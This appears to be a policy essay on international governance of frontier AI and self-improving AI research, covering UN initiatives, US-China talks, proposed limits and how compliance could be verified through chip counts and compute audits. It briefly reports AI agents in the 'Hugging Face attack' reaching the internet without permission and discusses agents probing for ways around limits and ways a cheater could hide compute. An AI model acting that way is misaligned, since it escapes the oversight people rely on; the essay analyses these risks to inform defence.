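In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that the UN's discussions of AI began in 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised the question of autonomous weapons. Broader work began a decade later. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023 and that all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact the next year, promising more cooperation.

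In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help countries agree on how to respond. The panel has 40 experts, whose three-year term began in February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. Neither body can give orders to companies or governments.

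On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

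The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

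The text doesn't mention self-improvement. The signatories didn't define any of the thresholds, though the ability to do AI research without people could be one. They didn't define deployment either. If it means release to customers, as it does in California and New York, a company could use an untested model to build its successor and still comply. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 set a much more specific red line on self-improvement.

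This vagueness probably made it easier for 20 governments to sign, and many details depend on technical work that nobody has finished. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) emphasizes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves governments to negotiate everything else.

Two days later, Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Bengio said individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and Altman also asked for better reporting. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.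 The council can bind UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could not impose a limit that either opposed.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that stayed out of the Call, made their own arrangement that week. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons with the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

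Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set limits on the US-China superintelligence dialogue almost at once, saying it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to Stan, the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Alerts limited to such incidents would be useful if a runaway agent attacked a power grid, but they might not require either country to report that a company had automated its research, since nothing would have gone wrong yet.

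France tried to bring governments and companies together on 9 November. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agreed that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, and committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. All of the countries except France had already signed the Call for Control.

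The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could each test a model, get the same worrying result and make opposite decisions.

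In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from its talks with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods is a sensible start, since it gives a rival little it could use to get ahead. But the emphasis on release again leaves out models used only internally.

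Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it is not limited to military decisions, but it is also less definite. Without a common text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement. They might disagree, for example, on whether a general who approves a machine's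 recommendation in two seconds counts as "involved".

A more solid precedent came in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. It covered only one kind of decision, and neither country was likely to have wanted AI to control it.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, eight weeks after the announcement, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials also had yet to settle the details of the incident channel.

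Around the same time, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Más Que Noticias' *Advierten que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026) reports that he wanted shared safety measures, common testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry these out alone.

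On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for leaders of the G20 group of large economies to agree at a summit in November 2027. He wants people to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers to report incidents, and independent experts to assess how companies manage risk. Unlike the Call for Control, his warning was explicitly about self-improvement. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports his concern that AI could start developing itself with little or no human involvement. The summit would come four months after July 2027, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's extrapolation. Burnham wants preparations to start immediately, which makes sense if that forecast is even roughly right.

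### Why they want different things

Trump objects to international rules partly because of who would make them. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI and would not permit rules that destroyed its potential. He called the technology "almost completely good", but accepted that it had "some bad elements" that people needed to watch. An American who agrees with him can therefore support a warning channel while refusing to give other countries a say over American companies.

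The United States used to be less wary of the UN on AI. In March 2024, according to Mills, it led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The resolution did not limit what American companies could build. American politicians disagree about such limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

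Washington's other reason is fear of China. In September Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In the previous section's game, this means a very large extra loss for coming second. That is a good reason not to stop alone if Chinese developers are close behind, but a weaker reason to reject a limit that binds both countries, because China would then have to stop too. Washington would need a way to verify that China had stopped, and the dialogue does not yet provide one.

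China supports talks, but Xi has not offered to slow down. His government has also set up its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, by Mills's count. China is likely reluctant partly because a freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Such restrictions give China reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down is also meant to hold it back.

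Both governments say people should stay in control of AI, and each fears that holding back would benefit the other. Their public statements don't show whether reassurance would be enough to stop both from racing, since a government that planned to race regardless would probably also say it favoured human control.

Smaller countries bear the risk without hosting the companies that create it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for signing the Call, writing that safeguards would require international cooperation "because these risks cross borders," according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Albanese signed two days after his office learned about the Medicare break-in. Australia could pass laws on what companies must report to it but could not inspect a data centre in Texas without American help.

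Dwan told Goldberg that governments in richer and poorer countries see the risks of AI differently. For many poorer countries, missing out on the technology is itself a danger. The signatories of the Call promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their own expertise. Stronger oversight and fairer access are both reasonable aims, but they can conflict. If developers restrict a dangerous model to a few trusted users, most of those users will probably be in rich countries.

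### How the talks on autonomous weapons went

In the UN's longest negotiation about AI, objections from countries with the technology held up binding rules. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross had said they should draft binding rules within a year. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt such rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. All member states had to agree, so they settled for two more years of talks, which might produce only voluntary rules.

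If those talks end on time, 15 years will have passed since the UN first took up the subject. In the meantime, armies have started using the technology. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now use AI to steer the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty on RSI by 2028, but the two cases differ. Dwan also thinks the diplomacy of military AI differs from that of AI governance more broadly. Countries at war are reluctant to give up a weapon they already use, whereas no country has fully autonomous AI research yet. An agreement on RSI would also need far fewer participants, perhaps a dozen countries, which could negotiate without giving 120 others a veto.

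The comparison is less encouraging about who would block an agreement, because the United States, which hosts nearly all the frontier developers, was part of the obstacle in Geneva. When talks on landmines and cluster bombs stalled under the same rule, willing countries wrote treaties elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties still did some good because many members had these weapons and destroyed them. A treaty against RSI among countries with no frontier developer would ban something none of them was about to do. It could still help if members agreed to deny developers that broke the rules access to chips, data centres or customers.

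### The case for acting nationally first

Some critics think global initiatives distract from what governments could do now. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, made this argument when the Call came out. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said politicians were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could quickly stop the companies' irresponsible behaviour by enforcing existing AI and hacking laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

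National action has clear advantages. There are few frontier developers, and most answer to American courts. National laws can also move much faster than the Geneva talks. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. One government's order thus affected users worldwide without negotiation.

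The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

A global body might also do harm, beyond being slow. If it had to see companies' most secret models to verify an agreement, a spy on its staff could steal them. If members could vote to pause a project, countries that were behind might vote to pause the leader's project even if it was safe. These are good reasons to limit what such a body can see and decide, but they do not apply to a channel for reporting incidents, which needs neither model weights nor the power to stop research.

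National governments can also abuse their powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The June order raised a milder version of this problem, since it was unclear what evidence justified it or how anyone could have it reviewed. Courts offer some protection within a country, but foreign users who lost access had no vote there and probably little chance of being heard in court.

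The main weakness of the argument for national action is that the laws it relies on still miss much of the danger. Hacking laws apply after a break-in, and prosecutors may have to prove that someone intended it. The AI Act reveals little about models that companies keep in-house, and the American state laws rely on companies' own summaries. Most of these gaps could be fixed without a treaty. Regulators could demand test data instead of summaries, and legislators could define "extensive" use and tell companies which measurements to report.

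But a government has to want to fix the problem. The United States could do more than any other country because the companies are there, but its president has promised not to let regulation stifle them. The EU can influence developers that want European customers by threatening to keep them out of its large market. Kenya and Singapore have much less leverage. For them, "national action first" largely means waiting for the United States to act, so it makes sense for them to press for international rules even if those take years.

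If foreign developers are only months behind, even an ideal American law would soon stop working without an agreement with China. That agreement would depend on national law, because the US government cannot tell China how much research AI does at OpenAI unless it knows, and China cannot offer comparable figures about its own companies unless it collects them. Without those figures, the two governments could use the incident channel to report accidents, but not to give early warning that one country was close to automating its research.

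## Proposed international limits and how compliance could be checked

Two governments can compare how much research AI does in their countries only if they measure it the same way. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, suggests how they could begin to do so. It is one of the mildest international proposals, while the strictest would ban training any model as large as today's best.

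### Shared measurements

OpenAI wants the AI safety institutes that many governments already run to agree on how to measure models' capabilities and how far companies have automated their research. The institutes would also agree on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, each government would decide whether to make the standards law.

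The plan therefore sets no limits by itself. A company whose figures showed that its research had become fully autonomous could carry on unless its own government objected. Comparable figures would still be better than those Anthropic and OpenAI publish now, and every stronger proposal depends on them. OpenAI also thinks a common reporting protocol would have helped with the Hugging Face attack, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). A protocol with a deadline could have shortened the 30 days when OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in but Australia did not.

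OpenAI wants the United States to lead this work. In May it backed a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a version in which the forum makes AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The offer of access would give countries a reason to join, which the September standards do not provide. It would also let the forum's leaders exclude people from a technology they may depend on.

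### Conditions for carrying on

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could let companies scale up automated research only under certain conditions, such as monitoring the automated work closely, consulting more widely, or keeping their models from improving by more than a set amount in a given period. Governments could also require some systems to run only on networks with no outside connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet without permission, which would have been much harder from such a network.

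Outside evaluators could test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare these evaluators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, who are stationed at American power plants, and to the staff of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks. An evaluator who came in every day could notice small changes that a quarterly summary leaves out. Amodei has made a similar proposal, which Altman supports, but InfoCom reports that there is still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation.

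*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should have in place by two points in time. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab helped write the paper. This shows that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on some details, though none of them spoke for a government.

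By the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and be able to catch agents that use a lot of compute for something nobody authorized. By the time agents can rapidly improve AI to the point of catastrophe, the company should promptly tell its home government about new dangers and protect its software from well-funded thieves and from the AI itself.

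Under the definition of "most", a company has reached this point if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. If agents have doubled the staff's output, giving them up would cut output by half. Laying off half the staff would probably reduce it by less, because the remaining people would have more compute each and could direct more agents. If Kwa is right that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, the company has probably passed this point.

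METR's estimate leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would slow down more by giving up AI or by losing half its staff. If AI alone made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, giving it up would reduce the speed by 41%. Losing half the staff would reduce the speed by 50% if speed is proportional to headcount, but by only 29% if speed grows with the square root of headcount.

Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Anthropic may therefore have reached the first deadline before anyone who started preparing when the paper came out could have been ready. Reaching the deadline would not automatically lead to action, because the paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Under the paper's reporting rule, a company would warn only its home government, and other countries would depend on that government to pass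 the warning on.

### An option to slow down

In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories did not say when the tools should be used to slow development. Their request is consistent with Anthropic's view in June that a pause means little unless developers can verify it.

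Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note that the letter's argument has three parts: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. They are not certain about any of this, but think the United States should take steps now that would have few downsides if the risk turned out to be overblown. They also suggest that good preparation might eventually let AI improve and spread faster than it does today.

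A pause can be verified only if the tools for checking it are ready in time. If monitoring equipment takes two years to build and research becomes fully automatic in one, governments won't have the equipment when they need it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters most. Slowing down now would use up some of the leaders' head start, but a later pause might not work without a way to check compliance.

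OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours continuing to develop AI while strengthening oversight, and coordinating a slowdown when necessary, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026). He thinks development should go as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He also called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

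Two companies have already slowed down somewhat without an agreement. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Verification would help OpenAI learn what other laboratories were doing, but it would reduce the disadvantage only if rivals turned out to be holding back too.

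### Limits on what anyone may build

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. OpenAI's reason is that even an AI system that acts as people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded their understanding.

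This proposal goes well beyond the September plan, but OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Until it does, the proposal remains a pledge that OpenAI would like its competitors to join.

The company would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

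perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A perplexity of 9 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute and tends to change smoothly as models improve, whereas many benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, however. Suppose one company's software splits every word into two tokens and its model has a perplexity of 3 per token, which is equivalent to choosing between 3 × 3 = 9 words. Another company treats each word as one token and reports a perplexity of 9. The two models predict equally well, although the second score looks much worse. The companies could convert their scores to a common unit, but they would also need to test on the same text, which neither model should have seen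 in training.

According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult. He also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that learns to reason for an hour before answering could become much better at research without predicting text any better. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help develop a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

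OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor their models. This seems a sensible place to start, because a company cannot enforce any other rule on agents it cannot monitor. But OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve, so passing the test once would not be enough.

### Treaties that could stop a project

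Researchers have proposed stronger international agreements for several years. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested "coordinated pausing", in which a company that finds dangerous capabilities in a model stops work on it, and other companies stop related work until they have adequate precautions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this and other proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable.

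The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a much stricter treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. It would require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. People could keep using existing AI.

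Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, about 20 times MIRI's limit. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China but acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | What would trigger it |
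|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nothing directly | Each government | A reportable incident or a failure of human oversight |
| Clymer and colleagues | Automated research without basic safeguards | Developers | AI does most of the research, or can quickly become catastrophic |
| Chan and colleagues | Scaling up automated research without meeting conditions | Governments, with outside evaluators | A developer is at the frontier or passes a capability threshold |
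| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Governments, with other countries | Left open |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Models too far beyond human ability | Left open | Perplexity and other tests |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Large projects that fail an audit | A network of safety institutes | Compute, then unacceptable risk |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and some research | A coalition of states | Compute |

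The treaties rely on compute largely because inspectors can measure it from outside. OpenAI's November proposal addresses the danger more directly but is much harder to check. None of the triggers in the table directly tests whether AI is building its successor without people.

### Where to draw the line

In September OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. This is weaker than the Beijing red line, which also requires human assistance, but both are meant to separate a dangerous kind of self-improvement from ordinary work. That distinction is hard to draw when AI already writes most of the code at some companies.

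Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion is fully autonomous, as in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The author wants laws against handing AI companies over to AI, enforced worldwide. But he thinks banning weak recursion would be a mistake, and he sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

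The two ends are easy to tell apart, but cases in between are harder. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make training cheaper. The agent designs and runs 200 experiments and recommends one of the results, which the researcher approves after reading a one-page summary. A person chose the goal and made the final decision, while AI did everything in between. If the company then lets the agent choose the next goal and the researcher still approves it, the code and the computers look the same as before.

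The share of code written by AI would be easy to measure, but a treaty that capped it at 50% would have forbidden Anthropic's methods some time between January 2025 and May 2026, when the company's share rose from a few percent to over 80%. There was no catastrophe, which supports the expectation of a researcher at a frontier company whom Field and colleagues interviewed. The researcher expected that AI might pass a threshold that now seems alarming and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

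A limit based on the speed of AI progress would lead to disputes about what caused the acceleration. In the amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Hyperdimensional, some critics replied that spending on compute explained much of the company's acceleration, or complained that METR's public report was too heavily redacted to judge. METR says it is confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. Hyperdimensional points out that companies have also bought far more compute for running models. A country ordered to stop would have strong reasons to raise similar objections.

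The people Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on red lines. One forecaster said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it is meant to prevent. Others doubted that anyone could enforce one. A researcher at a frontier company thought verification would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was another problem, since a line could block useful work if it comes too early and is useless if it comes too late.

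A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is hard to argue around, which is useful when the people applying it are under pressure to make an exception. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reporting on automation. Reporting is more flexible, but it protects people only if someone acts on the reports.

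The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is looking for thresholds based on how a system is set up, and Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This could avoid some of the vagueness that worried participants in Field and colleagues' study. An inspector could check whether an agent has permission to start a large training run, change the tests its successor must pass, or put the successor to work without a person's approval, even though "autonomous self-improvement" cannot be measured directly.

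Such a rule could still fail, because a person might approve every change without understanding it. Inspectors could look for signs of this, such as very short reviews or few rejections. A reviewer who approved 5,000 changes in an eight-hour shift would spend less than six seconds on each, which is too little time to supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is broad agreement that such systems need new oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

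### Counting chips and data centres

An agreement between rivals needs checks that work even if one side tries to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examine how states could carry out such checks. Physical things are the easiest to check.

Very few companies can make the specialized chips used to train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce nearly all the special memory that the chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore count most new chips before they left, give each one an ID and record where it went. They could later visit data centres to check that the chips were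 still there.

The concentrated supply of chips makes AI easier to control than most software, but a count of the chips would never be perfect. Companies have already sold millions of them without the records a count would need, and smugglers have brought restricted ones into China. China also makes its own AI chips, though so far they are less advanced and fewer in number. An agreement would have to cover its factories, and Chinese officials would want to inspect the American, Taiwanese and Dutch parts of the supply chain too. The advantage of a concentrated supply may shrink as China and others build new factories.

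Electricity use provides a second check. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. A cluster of 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts and looks like many other data centres. Sixteen chips need 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office could supply.

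A similar calculation explains the low limit on clusters in MIRI's draft. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second and might achieve 40% of this in a real training run. At that rate, the banned amount of 10^24 calculations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days and 16 chips almost five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could still train small models, but would have trouble breaking the main limit.

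### Looking inside the data centre

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a million AI agents doing research. Inspectors could start by asking the owner to account for all the time the chips were available.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner's records account for only 6.9 million, 300,000 are missing. At the speed above, that would be enough for about 4 × 10^23 calculations, or more than 40% of MIRI's limit. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips break down and stand idle, but inspectors would know to ask about the missing hours.

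Inspectors would also have to check that the records were true. In one proposed method, the developer saves copies of its model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but a copy that is later altered will no longer match it. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the records for 2% of the intervals are false, checking 100 intervals gives an 87% chance of catching at least one false record. If there are 10,000 intervals, these checks add only 1% to the amount of computing.

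Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to checking compliance, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as through whistleblower protection programmes. Many of these technologies either do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. Their report covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips.

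To check compliance with limits on self-improvement, inspectors would need to know who was directing the work. A chip does the same kinds of calculation whether an agent is writing a customer's website or a new training algorithm, so inspectors would have to see the agents' instructions and permissions and the record of human decisions. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could also continuously test internal models and interview technical staff.

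Staff are a valuable source of information about violations because a secret project normally involves many people, any of whom might report it. Checks that rely on staff would get weaker as AI did more of the research, because fewer people would know about a violation. A violation that once took 500 researchers might take five and a large number of AI agents, which are unlikely to report it.

Giving inspectors access also creates risks. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research inside companies have insider-level access to the companies' most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who secretly took over such a system could influence the models it helped to build. A foreign inspector who could give it instructions would be a bigger threat than one who could only read its logs. Companies will therefore want monitoring devices that reveal as little as possible, while rival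 governments will want proof that the devices hide nothing important.

### Ideas that leave no trace

A new algorithm can be described in a few pages, and finding it may take very little compute. In 2017, researchers at Google trained the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. An agreement that counted only clusters of more than 16 powerful chips would not have covered that training run.

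Making full use of the transformer took far larger machines than discovering it did, and inspectors could have found them. A treaty can therefore prevent people from exploiting a discovery at scale even if it cannot prevent the discovery. But a country could obey the treaty for years while its scientists secretly collected better algorithms, and then break it. Suppose a forbidden model normally takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train, and the country has made training 16 times as efficient. It could train the model in the same time with 6,250 chips. If it could use all 100,000 efficiently, it would finish in less than six days, perhaps before other governments had agreed on a response.

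Other countries would need to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 publication by the AI Futures Project, on both checking compliance with agreements and deterring rivals from scaling up automated research.

### A cap that gets looser

Public advances in training efficiency also weaken a fixed compute limit. Suppose countries agree to limit each training run to 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 4.5 months. After 18 months, that requirement will have halved four times, making training 16 times as efficient. A developer could then obey the limit and still train a model that would have needed 1.6 million chips for 90 days at the start.

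| Months after the agreement | A fixed cap of 100,000 chips is worth, in chips at the starting efficiency | Cap needed to hold ability where it was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| 18 | 1.6 million | 6,250 |
| 27 | 6.4 million | 1,563 |
| 36 | 25.6 million | 391 |

To hold AI systems' ability steady, the cap has to halve every 4.5 months. After three years it would apply to clusters of 391 chips, which many universities and companies could own, and in under five years it would fall to 16. Inspectors would then have to look for machines small enough to fit in a cupboard. A falling cap can therefore gain several years, but it cannot work indefinitely while algorithms keep improving.

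The assumed rate is fast, at slightly more than a sixfold gain a year, which is just above the range that Genewein and colleagues estimate. At the low end of their range, a threefold gain a year, training would be about 5 times as efficient after 18 months. The cap itself might slow efficiency gains further if useful experiments need nearly as much compute as the largest models. Automated research could instead speed them up, as in Chan and colleagues' accelerating case.

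The cap also does not cover how companies use finished models. A developer that has stopped training larger models could still use all its chips to run AI agents that look for ways around the limit. An agreement meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would therefore also have to cover research, for example by limiting the compute companies use for experiments and for agents that improve AI.

Such a limit would be harder to check than a cap on training, but inspectors could at least look for large amounts of compute. MIRI's draft also bans some research itself. This would close more of the gap, but it would mean policing what scientists may investigate and publish. Some of the participants who feared surveillance would probably think that goes too far.

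### What slowing down would cost

Anyone proposing a slowdown has to consider what people would lose by waiting. Hyperdimensional warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to block medical progress and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. The same ability in biology that helps someone make a virus could help others cure diseases.

Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year. A one-year delay would then mean five million more deaths, about the same as the expected toll of a 0.06% chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points would therefore save lives on balance. Even if AI could prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, the pause would only need to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

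This calculation makes a pause look well worthwhile to anyone who shares Christiano's view of the risk. The case is less clear for the person in the earlier example who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.15%. At that estimate, a one-year pause that led to five million deaths would have to remove more than 40% of the risk to be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a pause reduces the risk. If it only gave the lead to a more careless developer, people would lose the benefits and be in greater danger.

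Slowing research could also slow work on making AI safe. The Hyperdimensional post points out that every frontier company relies on AI to monitor other agents, improve security and study how to align models. A blanket ban on using AI to improve AI would forbid much of this. Setting conditions on automated research would do less damage, since people could still use AI for safety work under supervision. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also steer AI towards safety research and neglected diseases with tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing power.

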